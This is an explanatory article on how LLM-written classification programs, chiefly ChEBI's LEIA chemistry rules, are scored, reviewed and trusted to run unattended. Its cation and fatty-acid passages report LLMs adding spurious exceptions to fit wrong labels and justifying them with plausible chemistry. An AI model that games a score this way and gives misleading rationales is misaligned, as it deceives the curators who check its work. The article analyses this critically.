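# How AI-written classification rules are reviewed, trusted and allowed to run unattended

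## What an AI-written rule is and the stages before it runs unattended

A classification program is a short piece of code that checks whether an item, such as a molecule, a search result or a line in a server log, belongs to a class, and usually returns a reason with its answer. Programmers and domain experts have written such programs by hand for decades and mostly call them rules. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, can now write them from a description of the class and some examples. The finished program runs on an ordinary computer without the LLM and gives the same answer for a given item each time.

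That makes it tempting to let the program run unattended, which means acting on its answers with no person approving each one. Human approval is the slow and expensive part, but a person might notice a mistake that the program would otherwise repeat on every item the mistake affects.

### Asking every time, or writing a program once

An organisation that wants to use an LLM to sort items can send the model each item and record its answer, or it can ask the model once for a program and run that program on every item.

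Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, had an LLM write small Python programs that grade how relevant a document is to a given search topic. They compared the programs' grades with those of human assessors at NIST, the US standards institute, and those of an LLM that graded the documents directly. Writing the programs cost $0.17 to $0.49 per topic, and grading then took under a second per topic with no further model fees. A program becomes cheaper once grading all the documents directly would cost more than writing it, which in this experiment took roughly 200 to 350 documents per topic. The 2019 topics fell below that point, with programs costing about $0.18 per topic to write and direct grading of the test passages costing about $0.07.

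Chemical databases hold hundreds of millions of structures, which puts chemistry well past the break-even point. In *Chemical classification program synthesis using generative artificial intelligence*, Mungall, Malik and colleagues (2025) give the expense of calling an LLM for every structure as a reason to have the model write programs instead.

The saving can come with lower accuracy. On short passages from 2019 to 2021, the search programs agreed with the human assessors about as well as the LLM judge did. On a collection of longer documents about COVID-19, they did clearly worse, scoring 0.508 while the LLM judge scored 0.679, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

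A program is more repeatable than an LLM, which may give different answers to the same question. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven LLMs label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. Identical runs agreed closely, with a median kappa (another chance-corrected measure) of 0.91. Agreement fell to 0.76 when they kept the model but changed the set-up, for instance by putting six tweets in one prompt or asking for a confidence score. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the set-up. In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), single models gave the same label in all three runs for 81.1% to 89.1% of items.

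Turning the model's "temperature", the setting for randomness, down to zero makes its answers vary less between runs but doesn't eliminate the variation. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two such reruns matched on 96.7% and 93.3% of outcome labels. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the remaining variation to computers rounding numbers as they add them, so that the order of the additions can change the result. That order depends on how many requests the server is handling together, and so on what other users are doing. Engineers can remove this variation by keeping the order constant, but the model's answers could still change with the wording of the question.

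The third difference is that a program's criteria are written in its code, so a reader can find the line that produced a given result. An LLM can attach an explanation to each answer, but Agichtein and colleagues point out that it is difficult to verify which criteria determined the answer. The researchers did not measure how well people could read or check the programs. The median search program was about 70 lines long, and most of its decisions relied on term lists and text patterns.

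The drawback is that a program repeats its mistakes. One search topic was the meaning of cold bridging (heat escaping through gaps in a wall's insulation). The LLM wrote three programs independently, and Agichtein and colleagues averaged their grades so that one program's mistake would count for less. But all three searched for the phrase "cold bridge", "heat bridge" or "thermal bridge". One relevant passage used none of these and instead compared anything in the wall other than insulation to a bridge. The human assessor and the LLM that read it directly both gave it 2 out of 3. The programs gave it 0, and they would do the same to any passage that explained the idea without those phrases.

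Averaging does not help with a mistake that all three programs share, and neither does running them again. Rerunning a direct LLM judge does expose some of its unreliable answers. The direct judge also made mistakes. It gave a 2 to a passage about the first name Fatima, because the name means "baby's nurse" and the query asked what a baby nurse is called. But the programs' worst errors were giving 0 to passages that the assessors had graded 3. They did this to more than a quarter of such passages in the 2019 and 2020 collections, mostly in a few topics.

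### The alkane program

Alkanes are among the simplest classes in chemistry, so the alkane program that Mungall and colleagues published is a convenient example. Its input is a SMILES string, a line of text that encodes a molecule. Letters stand for atoms, matching digits mark where a ring closes, and the software fills in most of the hydrogens. For example, octane is CCCCCCCC, cyclohexane (six carbons in a ring) is C1CCCCC1, and ethanol is CCO.

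After checking that the string is valid, the program runs four tests. The full code in the preprint by Mungall and colleagues shows that it stops at the first failure and returns the reason for it:

1. Every atom must be carbon or hydrogen. The reason for failure is "Contains atoms other than carbon and hydrogen".
2. Every bond must be single. Double and triple bonds have their own message.
3. There must be no rings ("Contains rings, not acyclic").
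4. A molecule with n carbons must have 2n + 2 hydrogens, the formula that chemists write as CnH2n+2. If the count is off, the message gives the expected number.

Octane passes the first three tests. It also fits the formula, since it has 8 carbons and 18 hydrogens, and 2 × 8 + 2 is 18, so the answer is yes. Cyclohexane contains only carbon and hydrogen, joined by single bonds, but fails because it has a ring. It would also fail the formula test, with 12 hydrogens where the rule requires 14, but the program stops before checking that. Ethanol fails immediately because it contains an oxygen atom.

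The formula test is needed to reject fragments such as the methyl radical, which has one carbon and three hydrogens and passes the other three tests. For an ordinary uncharged molecule in one piece, the test is redundant, so someone tidying the code could easily delete it. Such a molecule always has 2n + 2 hydrogens for n carbons if it contains only carbon and hydrogen, with single bonds and no rings.

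A person wrote this program, and Mungall and colleagues put it in the prompt as an example for the LLM to follow. The project's website, *LEIA*, shows an alkane program that the LLM wrote, with the same four tests but the ring test moved to the front. Cyclohexane fails at the first test and ethanol at the second, and all three molecules get the same answers as before. This is weak evidence of the model's skill, since its prompt probably included an alkane program.

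The code alone can't settle whether "no" is the right answer for cyclohexane, because that depends on which definition of an alkane is chosen. IUPAC's *alkanes* (2025), an entry in the international compendium of chemical terms, restricts the class to acyclic hydrocarbons with the formula CnH2n+2, and the program follows this definition. UCLA's *Illustrated Glossary of Organic Chemistry* defines an alkane as any hydrocarbon without pi bonds (the extra bonds in double and triple bonds) and pictures cyclohexane as an example. A chemist using that glossary would call the program wrong on every ring-shaped alkane in the database.

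### Counting the mistakes

Suppose someone runs a program on 1,000 molecules, 50 of which belong to the class. With invented counts, the result might be:

| | In the class | Not in the class | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program returns yes | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Program returns no | 5 | 935 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The 15 molecules that the program wrongly put into the class are false positives, and the 5 members that it wrongly left out are false negatives. Precision is the share of yes answers that are right, 45 out of 60, or 0.75. Recall is the share of true members that the program found, 45 out of 50, or 0.90. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90), or about 0.82. Accuracy would be 98%, but it is not very informative here, because a program that always returned no would reach 95% without finding any members.

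A program's precision depends on how common the class is in the collection, so it can change even when the error rates don't. If the same program runs on a million molecules, of which only 1,000 belong to the class, and makes mistakes at the same rates, it finds 900 of the members and adds nearly 15,800 false positives. Only about 5% of its yes answers are then right. Mungall and colleagues use a program's precision on the training examples as the confidence for each of its yes answers, and they warn that this figure can shift when new molecules come from a different mix.

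All these measures also rely on labels, the classes recorded for items in the test data, and labels can be wrong. *Curated Validation*, a page on the same project website, describes a case in which the database listed octadecanedioic acid as an alkane. The program returned no because the molecule contains oxygen, and a human expert agreed. A test against the recorded label counts this correct answer as a false negative.

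### From draft to unattended use

A new program can go through several kinds of checks before it runs unattended. The order below is a summary, not an established standard. Real projects skip stages, merge them or return to earlier ones.

1. Draft. The code exists and runs, and nobody yet knows how often its answers are right.
2. Test on labelled data. Developers score the program on a held-out test, meaning labelled items that they did not use in writing it. They get precision and recall, as trustworthy as the labels are.
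3. Expert reading. A curator, a domain expert who checks and corrects entries in a database or a set of rules, compares the code with the meaning of the class. The cyclohexane question is more likely to surface here than in a test, which inherits whatever definition the labels follow.
4. Suggestion. The program proposes answers on new items and a person approves or rejects each one. This builds up a record on real cases, provided that the person really looks.
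5. Log-only mode. The program runs on live data and stores its answers, but nobody acts on them. Mistakes do no harm at this stage. They also draw no complaints, so someone has to go through the log to find them.
6. Unattended use with sampled checks. The organisation acts on every answer, and people examine some of them afterwards. How many they need to examine is a statistical question with an answer that depends on how rare the errors are.
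7. Withdrawal. Someone switches the rule off because it made errors, or because the class or the data changed. What it already did stays done unless somebody repairs it.

A conflict check compares the program's answers with those of another classifier and sends disagreements to a person. It can be added at almost any stage. Wolfram's *AlkaneQ*, a separate alkane test in a commercial programming language, returns true for octane and false for a ring-shaped hydrocarbon with five carbons. The program of Mungall and colleagues would give the same answers on both. This agreement is some evidence that the program is coded correctly, but not that its definition of an alkane is right, because both tests exclude rings by the same convention.

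Mungall and colleagues propose a shorter path for ChEBI, the chemical database whose classes their programs encode. Curators would examine the programs' answers and investigate any that conflicted with their own knowledge or with another classifier. As their confidence in a program grew, they could mark it as trusted and let it run automatically. An audit of the code might justify this even before the program had a track record. The proposal does not specify how much confidence is enough.

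### Trusting a rule and trusting its writer

A curator who has read the alkane program and watched it handle thousands of molecules has reason to trust it. That reason does not apply to the next program from the same LLM, or even to a revised version of this one, since changing a single line can alter the answers. With thousands of classes to cover, nobody will want to build trust from scratch for each program, so people also come to rely on the process that produces the rules, which consists of the model, the prompt, the examples and the tests.

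Evidence about a rule-writing process comes from looking at many of its rules together. Mungall and colleagues found that a program's F1 on its training examples strongly predicted its F1 on held-out molecules, with a correlation of 0.91. The training score therefore indicates in advance which programs are worth a curator's time and which to discard.

Trust in the process holds only while the process stays the same. With the same number of attempts, programs from OpenAI's o3-mini averaged an F1 of 0.346 across classes, compared with 0.172 for programs from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both models are now well out of date, but newer ones differ too. When Agichtein and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 5.5 as the writer with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B and kept the prompts, tests and repair step the same, agreement with the human assessors on the 2021 topics dropped from 0.653 to 0.344.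 The replacement's programs also tended to grade too low. A flaw in the writer can affect many rules, just as a flaw in one rule affects many items, so a team that switches to a cheaper model has to re-establish its trust in the process.

A good process can still produce a bad rule. In the search experiment, the programs failed badly on a few topics, and an average over all topics would not show this. Trust in the process can justify a lighter check on each new rule, but it is a poor reason to skip the check.

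### How much error is acceptable

F1 gives false positives and false negatives the same weight, but they rarely matter equally in practice. In the invented table, if a person needs one minute to review each answer, reviewing all 1,000 takes almost 17 hours. If each of the 20 mistakes takes a curator ten minutes to repair later, repairs take a little over three hours, so unattended use is the better choice, assuming that somebody finds the mistakes. If the class is instead "fraudulent claim", the scores are the same, but the 15 false positives are people facing a false accusation, and the time saved goes to the organisation that accused them. An organisation that considers only the effects on itself will remove the reviewer too early whenever the harm falls on someone else.

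It also matters whether anyone can undo the harm. A program has an advantage over a person or a direct LLM judge because, once someone corrects the faulty line, they can rerun the program over the stored items to find every answer that changes. For a wrong entry in a chemical database, that is most of the repair, though other databases may have copied the error. If a rule wrongly stopped a household's benefits, the rerun can identify the household and the date, but the household has already gone months without income.

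## ChEBI: language models write programs that classify molecules

ChEBI (Chemical Entities of Biological Interest) is a free database of molecules that play a part in living things, including drugs and pesticides. The European Bioinformatics Institute runs it, and many other biology databases use its identifiers to specify exactly which molecule an entry refers to.

The database also sorts its molecules into a hierarchy of thousands of classes. Methanol is a primary alcohol, for example, so it is also an alcohol. Because a molecule belongs to every class above its own, one wrong placement can create several wrong classifications.

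Curators do much of the sorting by hand. Malik, Arsalan and colleagues (2025), in *ChEBI*, describe how a curator creates a new entry by drawing the structure, choosing its place in the hierarchy, and adding synonyms, references and links to other databases. At the time, curators had fully checked 61,961 of the database's 201,471 entries, less than a third. Many of the others arrived in bulk from partner databases, including more than 31,000 natural products in 2024. Checked entries get three stars, and imported ones get two.

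ChEBI's curators cannot keep up with the supply of molecules. *Chebifier* (Glauer, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the curated part of ChEBI grows by about 100 entries a month. PubChem, a much larger database without manual curation, grows by roughly 300,000 a month, according to *Chebifier 2* (Flügel, Glauer and colleagues). At 100 a month, curators would need about 250 years to curate one month of PubChem's additions.

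ChEBI's curators already have some automated help from ClassyFire, a classifier built on more than 9,000 structure patterns that experts selected. But its developers have not updated it since 2016, the patterns are not public, and its classes do not match ChEBI's, so a person has to translate and check its suggestions. Mungall and colleagues used LLMs to write rules for ChEBI's own classes, in a form that curators could read and edit.

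### The Learn-Execute-Iterate-Adapt loop

Their method, Learn-Execute-Iterate-Adapt or LEIA, produces one Python program per class:

1. The LLM receives the name of the class, its ChEBI definition, some of its member molecules and a hand-written example program (the alkane program). The prompt asks it to reason first and then write a function that returns yes or no with a short explanation.
2. The software runs this function on all the training molecules, both members and non-members.
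3. It compares the answers with ChEBI's labels and calculates F1. A program that crashes scores zero.
4. If F1 is below 0.8, the LLM receives a new prompt with its own program, molecules that the program misclassified, the explanations that came with those answers, and any error messages. It then writes a revised version.
5. The loop stops when a program reaches 0.8 or after four attempts.

The third step deals well with LLMs' familiar tendency to sometimes call functions that do not exist. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly used "rdDecomposition", which has never been part of RDKit, the programs' chemistry library. An error like this normally crashes the program, so the LLM receives the error on its next attempt.

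A program that runs but gets the class wrong is harder to catch, because the loop only tests whether the program's output agrees with the labels and never checks the code against the definition. Mungall and colleagues also tried leaving the definition out of the prompt, which made no difference to the scores. The LLMs may have already learned what most of the classes meant, or the examples and feedback may have outweighed the definition.

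### The benchmark

Mungall and colleagues built their test from release 237 of ChEBI. They kept classes that had a written definition and between 25 and 5,000 members, which left 1,364 classes and 177,875 molecules. They used 80% of the molecules to write the programs and held back the other 20%.

They wrote programs for only 346 of the classes, choosing those linked to other databases, such as collections of metabolic pathways, because those links suggest that biologists use the classes. Chebifier, the neural network that Glauer and colleagues trained to imitate ChEBI's curators, covered 242 of the 346, so the comparison between the two methods uses only those.

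Many of the classes are small, with a median of 90 members according to chemkg's *Benchmark Summarization*, a page on the project's website. A class with 25 members has about five in the held-out test set, and missing one of those five lowers recall by 20 percentage points.

The benchmark also treats every molecule that ChEBI doesn't list under a class as a non-member. That label is correct if a curator considered the molecule and rejected it, but it may be wrong if nobody has classified the molecule yet, and the benchmark doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

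### Scores from early 2025

Macro F1 and micro F1 are two common ways to average F1 over many classes. Macro F1 is the mean of the classes' separate scores, so a class with 25 members counts as much as one with 5,000. Micro F1 pools all the answers before calculating a single score, so large classes and programs with many false positives dominate it. The preprint by Mungall and colleagues swapped the two definitions. The published version corrected this, and the figures below follow the published version.

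| Model and settings | Macro F1 | Micro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best program for each class from all nine runs | 0.469 | 0.304 |
| o3-mini, up to six attempts | 0.384 | 0.201 |
| o3-mini | 0.346 | 0.156 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.231 | 0.174 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.216 | 0.105 |
| o1 | 0.214 | 0.151 |
| GPT-4o, up to six attempts | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| GPT-4o | 0.191 | 0.125 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.172 | 0.084 |
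| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, told that labels may be wrong | 0.117 | 0.166 |

These are scores on held-out molecules. The two runs with six attempts also had a higher target F1 of 0.9. The first row is a collection that Mungall and colleagues assembled by taking the program with the best training score for each class. Their baseline, which matched molecules against the general structures that ChEBI attaches to some classes, had a macro F1 of 0.137.

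Only 28% of classes had a program that scored above 0.7 in training, so most never reached the target and the loop usually ended because it ran out of attempts. Programs did best on very simple classes, such as polonium atoms, and on fats with a recognisable glycerol backbone, such as triglycerides. They did worse on classes whose molecules have many rings and on broad groupings not defined by structure.

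Against Chebifier, the best programs found about as many of the true members but let in far more non-members:

| | Macro precision | Macro recall | Macro F1 | Micro precision | Micro recall | Micro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best programs | 0.402 | 0.760 | 0.461 | 0.175 | 0.767 | 0.286 |
| Chebifier | 0.576 | 0.748 | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.808 | 0.690 |

A micro precision of 0.175 means the programs gave nearly five wrong yes answers for each right one, judged by the labels. Mungall and colleagues explain that the gap is so much wider in the micro scores because many of the classes with poor programs are also large. A user could leave those classes out, since their training scores were already low.

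The comparison probably makes Chebifier look better than it is. Mungall and colleagues held the test molecules back from the LLMs, but Glauer and colleagues had trained Chebifier on 85% of the molecules they took from an earlier release of ChEBI, so it had probably seen many of the test molecules and their labels. I can't say how much this helped, but I doubt it accounts for the whole gap in precision.

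The scores show what the method could do in early 2025. The published collection of programs, *C3PO* (2025), has had no new version since August of that year. Current models would very likely write better code, but their programs would still have to match the same labels, which a correct program cannot do for some classes.

### Wrong labels and unwritten conventions

A cation is an atom or molecule with a positive charge. RDKit has a function that returns the charge, so a program that identifies cations should need only a few lines. The LLM's first attempt was short and logically correct but scored only 0.6, because many of the labels were wrong. Mungall and colleagues give the example of 2'-hydroxyrifampicin(1-), which ChEBI listed as a cation even though the "1-" in its name indicates a negative charge.

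The loop presented these disagreements to the LLM as mistakes in its program, and the LLM responded by adding exceptions. After five more attempts, the program accepted some molecules with no overall charge if they contained phosphorus and at least 30 carbon atoms. It rejected some positively charged molecules for being too light, and it specifically excluded manganese with a charge of +7, which is a cation. This version had a higher F1 than the correct one.

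The LLM gave chemical reasons for these changes. For instance, it wrote that the charge on some small molecules depends on the acidity of their surroundings. That is true, but ChEBI's definition depends only on whether the charge is present. A curator who read this explanation without knowing about the bad labels might mistake the exceptions for expert knowledge.

A single missing label can spoil a program. ChEBI defines a 2-hydroxy fatty acid as any fatty acid with a hydroxy group (an oxygen and a hydrogen) at a particular position. L-isoleucic acid fits this definition, and the early programs correctly included it. But it was an imported two-star entry that nobody had placed in the class, so it was labelled a non-member in the benchmark. To exclude it, the LLM required at least eight carbons in the chain. The new program wrongly rejected a held-out member of the class whose chain had only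 five.

No rule about chain length could have fitted these labels, because the members that chemkg lists for this class include a molecule with the same atoms and bonds as L-isoleucic acid, but with no spatial arrangement recorded. Mungall and colleagues found the problem because the explanation, "chain too short", seemed odd to them. They reported the missing label, and ChEBI's curators confirmed it.

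The icosanoid program went wrong after the LLM revised it to fit a correctly labelled molecule. Icosanoids derive from fatty acids with 20 carbons, and the LLM's first program included a limit on length. The feedback then contained 2,3-dinor-PGE1, a real icosanoid with only 18 carbons, so the LLM removed the limit. According to Mungall and colleagues, the length requirement should apply to the fatty acid that the molecule comes from. The program could not check this because a SMILES string describes only the finished molecule. The limit had been a rough substitute, and without it the program accepted molecules that the first version would have excluded.

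For wax esters, it is unclear whether the program or the database is wrong. These are compounds of a fatty acid and an alcohol, and chemists typically require a chain of at least 12 carbons. The best program enforced this minimum for the alcohol part and scored 0.94 in training. It then rejected decyl palmitate, whose alcohol part has 10 carbons, although ChEBI lists it as a wax ester. ChEBI's written definition has no minimum length, and the training set contained no examples with shorter chains from which the LLM could have inferred the curators' practice. Someone has to decide which chain lengths qualify and write that into the definition. Glauer and colleagues similarly argue that automation cannot replace the work of reaching agreement on contested classes.

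A held-out test can expose a program that has memorised individual training molecules, but it offers limited protection against label errors, because its labels come from the same database. If the training and test labels share a systematic error, a program that reproduces the error scores well on both. Average F1 was 0.465 on the training molecules and 0.469 on the held-out ones. Such close scores would ordinarily be reassuring, but they would also be expected if both sets contained the same kinds of wrong label.

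Mungall and colleagues tried telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet that some of the labels might be wrong and that it could trust its own judgement. Macro F1 fell by about half, from 0.231 to 0.117. Some of that drop may be unfair, because the test penalises a program that is right when the label is wrong. But the drop is so large that the model was probably overruling many correct labels too.

### Learning from checked molecules only

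The benchmark included two-star entries because Mungall and colleagues expected the larger training set to help. They later concluded that including them had probably made the programs worse. *HyDI* (Flügel and Mossakowski, 2026) used only three-star molecules, which left 51,670.

They also produced their rules without an LLM. They used inductive logic programming, an older technique in which software searches for a logical rule that separates members from non-members. Each molecule becomes a list of facts, such as "atom 2 is a nitrogen" or "atoms 2 and 6 share an aromatic bond". The search looks for the rule h with the lowest cost:

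cost(h) = size(h) + α·FN(h) + β·FP(h)

Here size is the number of conditions in the rule, FN and FP are its false negatives and false positives on the training examples, and α and β are weights. With both weights set to 1, an extra condition has to remove at least two errors to be worth adding. LEIA doesn't penalize length, so an exception that fixes a single wrong label still improves the score. An exception like the manganese one needs two conditions, one for the element and one for the charge, so under this formula the penalty for its length would outweigh the one error it removes. Flügel and Mossakowski also ran versions that gave one type of error a weight of 3, which can make a one-off exception worth adding again.

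They then combined the rules with a neural network. The network handled the upper levels of the hierarchy. For each of the 825 classes at the bottom, they used either a rule or the network, whichever did better on validation data. The rules did at least as well as the network in 314 classes. The combined system had a macro F1 of 0.731, compared with 0.737 for the network alone.

Both figures include 1,494 classes where the network made the predictions in both systems, which makes the rules' performance look closer to the network's than it was. Over only the 314 classes with rules, average F1 was about 0.66 for the combined system and 0.69 for the network alone. The rules also depend on the network. For example, the rule for pyrazoles checks for two adjacent nitrogen atoms in an aromatic ring, but a match counts only if the network has already placed the molecule in the parent class, diazoles.

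Using only checked molecules made small classes a bigger problem, because some had just two or three members in the validation set and a rule could be chosen by luck. In one group of 24 classes, the chosen rules scored 0.481 on the test set, while the network would have scored 0.674. A few of those classes were also unsuitable for this kind of rule. Structure does not define a bioconjugate, and recognising a diterpene would require counting 20 carbon atoms, which was not feasible with the facts available to the rule.

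In version 1.2.0 of *chebILP*, the software behind this work, released in September 2026, users can have an LLM write small definitions that the rule learner uses as building blocks. The instructions use Claude Opus 5 as their example. The software rejects definitions that it cannot parse or run safely, but this check does not catch chemical errors. The software's page gives no accuracy figures for this option.

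These definitions go into a shared library, whereas each LEIA program stands alone. If ChEBI changed its definition of a fatty acid, someone would have to update every LEIA program that contains its own version. With a library, they could make the change once, but a mistake in a shared definition would also affect every class that uses it.

### The history of one program

Mungall and colleagues saved every attempt as a separate commit in git, a system that programmers use to keep old versions of their code. Each commit has a comment containing the LLM's reasoning and, from the second attempt on, the feedback it received. Anyone can therefore look up when a strange condition entered a program and which molecules led to it.

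Their example is the program for glycerophosphocholines, a group that includes common components of cell membranes. Its first version scored 0.89, which would have ended the loop at the usual target of 0.8, so this history must come from one of the runs with a target of 0.9. The score rose slightly, fell on the fourth attempt and reached 0.974 on the fifth, where the loop stopped. The program scored 0.970 on held-out molecules. The main text of both the preprint and the published article gives the training score as 0.974, as does chemkg's *Glycerophosphocholine*, the project's page about this program. A figure caption in both versions gives 0.917, which looks like a mistake.

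The final program searches a molecule for three structural patterns and returns yes if it finds any of them. It is short enough to check by hand, and doing so reveals a problem that is not obvious from the score or the history. According to the comments in the code, a glycerophosphocholine may carry at most one fatty-acid chain, and molecules with two are false positives. The first pattern is meant to describe a backbone with no chains, but it also matches molecules with two, because the letter O in it matches an oxygen atom whether or not a chain is attached.

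The other two patterns have no effect, because any molecule that matches either of them also matches the first. For a molecule with two chains, the program returns yes and gives "Found free glycerol backbone connectivity" as its reason, although the backbone is not free.

The high F1 suggests that ChEBI counts these molecules as members. If so, the code gives the right answer and the comment is wrong, and a careful programmer who changed the code to match the comment could break a working program. An expert who read only the comments and explanations would misunderstand what the program does.

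Error reports for programs like this should also name the commit, because versions can behave differently. chemkg describes a molecule that a glycerophosphocholine program rejected with the message "No glycerol backbone found". The code on the same page cannot produce that message, so the example must come from a different version.

### The confidence attached to each answer

The confidence in a yes answer is the program's precision on the training molecules. For a no answer, Mungall and colleagues use the negative predictive value, which is the share of no answers that are right. It equals TN / (TN + FN), where TN and FN are the numbers of true and false negatives. The invented program in the first section would have a confidence of 0.75 in each yes and, because 935 of its 940 no answers were right, 0.995 in each no.

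Every molecule that gets the same answer from a program also gets the same confidence, so a textbook member of the class and a borderline case both get 0.75. Flügel and colleagues, who reuse the programs in Chebifier 2, set the confidence to 1 for every answer and weight each program by its F1 score instead.

Like accuracy, confidence in a "no" answer means very little when the class is rare. If a class has 90 members among 177,875 molecules, a program that always answers "no" would still have a confidence of 0.9995.

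Confidence in a yes answer depends on the labels, which have the problems described above. Mungall and colleagues show what several programs returned for octadecanedioic acid, a chain of 18 carbons with an acid group at each end. The dicarboxylic acid program returned yes with a confidence of 0.25. The answer was correct, because a dicarboxylic acid is a molecule with two such acid groups, and the curator agreed.

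The icosanoid program, which had lost its length limit, also returned yes, with a confidence of 1.0. Its explanation mentioned "multiple double bonds", but this molecule's only double bonds are in its two acid groups. A database that automatically accepted every answer with confidence above 0.9 would have added the wrong class and left out the right one.

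## ChEBI: checking the programs against a curator and other classifiers

ChEBI's labels are too unreliable to be the only test of which programs to trust, so Mungall and colleagues propose also using curators and other classifiers. ChEBI could start using the programs before it had a good one for every class. Many other biology databases already work this way, using logical definitions for part of their hierarchy and sorting the rest by hand.

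ChEBI would start by using the highest-scoring programs to suggest classes for molecules. Curators would examine the suggestions, using Chebifier and ClassyFire for comparison, and investigate conflicts, after which they could adjust the program. They would continue until they trusted a program to run alone, unless an audit of its code had justified that trust in advance. The programs would be on GitHub, where outsiders could propose changes as pull requests, which a maintainer accepts or rejects.

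The proposal leaves open whether a trusted program keeps its status after someone edits it, which matters more once outsiders can propose edits.

Starting with the highest-scoring programs still relies on ChEBI's labels, so it favours programs that reproduce ChEBI's mistakes, as happened with cations. An audit could catch those mistakes, but only if the auditor runs the code on well-chosen molecules as well as reading it, because the code's comments can be misleading, as they are in the glycerophosphocholine program.

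### A curator reviews 221 disagreements

In the preprint of their paper, Mungall and colleagues tested whether the program or the label was wrong when the two disagreed. They took every class whose best program scored at least 0.8 and sampled three false positives and three false negatives from each. Several LLMs then judged whether each molecule belonged to the class. The prompt could include abstracts of relevant papers or, for GPT-4o, a drawing of the molecule. This left 221 cases in which, according to the preprint, the program and the LLMs agreed. These cases must come from at least 37 classes, since each class supplied at most six.

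Adnan Malik, a ChEBI curator and the second author of the paper, then examined each case. Malik disagreed with the database's label in 42% of them and agreed with the LLMs in 84%.

The 42% comes from a sample containing only molecules that a fairly good program had classified differently from ChEBI, so it is not ChEBI's overall error rate. For example, one glycerophosphocholine program had 30 false positives and 30 false negatives at an F1 of 0.97, which implies about 970 true positives and about 1,000 listed members. If 42% of the false negatives were label errors, about 13 of those 1,000 members, or 1.3%, would be wrongly listed. The real figure could be higher, because the program may reproduce some of ChEBI's mistakes and nobody sampled the cases where the two agreed.

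Taken literally, the two percentages contradict each other. In every case, the program and the label give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. If the LLMs always gave the program's answer, Malik could agree with them only by disagreeing with the label, so the two percentages should be equal.

They can both be correct if the LLMs agreed with one another but not always with the program. For example, out of 100 cases:

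| | Malik agrees with the LLMs | Malik disagrees with the LLMs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLMs support the label | 42 | 0 |
| LLMs reject the label | 42 | 16 |

Malik then agrees with the LLMs in 84 cases and rejects the label in 42. Other splits are also possible, but in all of them the LLMs support the label in at least 42% of cases. One figure is exactly double the other, so there may also be a counting error.

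This matters for the trust proposal, which has curators spend their time on conflicts. If the share of wrong labels is 84%, the programs were right in about five out of six disagreements. If it is 42%, they were wrong in more than half, and a curator who usually sided with the program would make the database worse.

Mungall and colleagues do not report whether Malik saw the LLMs' answers before judging the cases. Seeing them could have raised the agreement. Malik was also the only curator, so there is no measure of how often two curators would agree, and they might disagree about classes such as wax esters.

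The published article omits the review, and none of its listed supplementary files covers it. Mungall and colleagues write in the article that they are carrying out a more extensive manual evaluation of ChEBI's classifications. I wouldn't rely on either percentage until those results appear.

The preprint also describes a smaller test, without a curator, on terpenoids, a large family of natural products. GPT-4o looked at drawings of 107 molecules on which the programs and ChEBI disagreed, and it supported ChEBI's label for only 40%. It rejected the label for two closely related molecules, but described aflastatin A as a long chain and aflastatin B as a porphyrin, a type of large ring found in haemoglobin. At least one of these descriptions must be wrong, which is a reason to treat its answers with caution. Current models would probably read the drawings better, but someone would still need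 to check their answers against a chemist's.

### Octadecanedioic acid

Octadecanedioic acid, the molecule that ChEBI wrongly listed as an alkane, was one of the cases in the LLM review. ChEBI had placed it under octadecane, an alkane with the same number of carbons, so it inherited the classes "long-chain alkane" and "alkane". ChEBI also correctly listed it as a dicarboxylic acid, which contains oxygen and so cannot be an alkane.

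GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude and DeepSeek all rejected the alkane label, and so did the curator. Mungall and colleagues reported the error and ChEBI corrected it. They also ran five of the LLM-written programs on the molecule:

| Class | Program's answer | Confidence | Assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Icosanoid | Yes | 1.0 | Wrong: icosanoids come from 20-carbon fatty acids, and this molecule has 18 carbons |
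| Alkane | No | 0.99 | Right |
| Fatty acid | Yes | 0.697 | Disputed |
| Long-chain fatty acid | Yes | 0.693 | Disputed |
| Dicarboxylic acid | Yes | 0.25 | Right |

Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.9, the example value in the previous section, would not help, because ChEBI would have to set it at 0.25 or below to accept "dicarboxylic acid", and would then accept everything else too.

The icosanoid program's confidence of 1.0 means the program had no false positives in training. ChEBI did not list octadecanedioic acid as an icosanoid, so this molecule was probably not in the training set, unless the figure is rounded. The figure also does not show how many yes answers it is based on.

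A conflict check would work better than a threshold. It would send a curator the wrong answer, "icosanoid", because it conflicts with ChEBI's existing record, but not the right answer, "dicarboxylic acid", which matches it. A new molecule would have no record, so the check would depend on another classifier giving a different answer.

The fatty acid answers are harder to settle. The curator and the program both classified the molecule as a fatty acid, but Mungall and colleagues, who include that curator, write that it is a derivative of a fatty acid. If that is right, both answers were wrong, probably because both were based on a looser definition.

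### Chebifier 2's weighted vote

Chebifier 2 combines the answers of the LLM-written programs with those of three other classifiers. Two of these are neural networks that Flügel and colleagues trained on ChEBI's labels. One takes SMILES strings as input, and the other takes molecules as graphs of atoms and bonds. The third classifier, ChemLog, uses rules based on logical definitions that people wrote.

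For each class, every classifier that covers it votes yes or no. The weight of a vote is:

weight = confidence × trust × model weight

- Confidence depends on how far a network's output is from 0.5, the line between no and yes. An output of 0.5 has a confidence of 0, and an output of 0 or 1 has a confidence of 1. The programs' answers always have a confidence of 1.
- Trust is 1 + F1, using the classifier's F1 for that class on validation data.
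- Model weight is a number that the user can set to favour one classifier. It is left out below.

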